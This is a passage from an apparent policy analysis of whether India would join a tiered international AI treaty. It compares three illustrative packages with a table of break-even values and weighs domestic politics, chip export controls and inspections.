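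Some domestic pressure would favour joining. Basu writes that no Indian government can stay in power if it ignores the country's economic and security constraints. He uses former foreign secretary Shyam Saran's term for India, a "premature power", meaning one with great ambitions but severe development needs. Millions of people work in technology services, and their employers increasingly depend on American models. If refusal meant losing those models, the companies would lobby hard for a deal. A prime minister could probably win support for a treaty that protected jobs and kept India's options open, but it would be much harder to win support for one that named India as a second-rank power, particularly just before the general election due in 2029.

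### Three packages

These terms could combine into many agreements, but most would resemble one of three packages. The table lists illustrative values of T and L for each package and leaves the other numbers unchanged.

| Package | T | L | India joins if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for India alone | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| One rule for all | 0 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Fixed lower tier with benefits | 30 | 45 | 0.70 |

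India would be most likely to accept an exception for itself. The leading states would keep their tiers but give India a recognised right to train large models, in return for inspections of civil sites and strict control of chip exports. This is close to what India accepted in 2008, and its signature in San Francisco suggests that it still likes to join restricted groups. An Indian government could present the exception as recognition. Washington could offer it without giving up much, though a later president might withdraw it. If the tiers came from an agreement with Beijing, China would probably block the exception or demand one for Pakistan, and other developing countries would think India had abandoned them.

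One rule for all is the next most likely option for India to accept. India could defend it in public more easily than an exception, and would not have to desert its partners. But the rule would bring India no special benefits, and Indian officials have never said they would accept a limit on development. They would probably refuse if the rule let the leaders keep a large stock of superior models. The leaders are also less likely to offer this package because it would require the most of them, though a serious accident could quickly make them more willing.

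India would be least likely to accept a fixed lower tier, even with generous supplies of chips and a promise of access. Washington and Beijing would find this package the easiest to agree on, so India may well receive such an offer. India already lives with unwritten lower ranks, and it might accept the restrictions of a lower tier as licence conditions or a private understanding while rejecting them in a treaty.

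This ranking depends heavily on L. If L, India's loss from a permanent written rank, were only 20, as in the original example, the break-even point would fall to 0.45 with the same benefits, and the fixed tier would be the best of the three offers. Technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw's claim that small models can do nearly all the work implies a low L, while Modi's promise of a place in the top three implies a high one.
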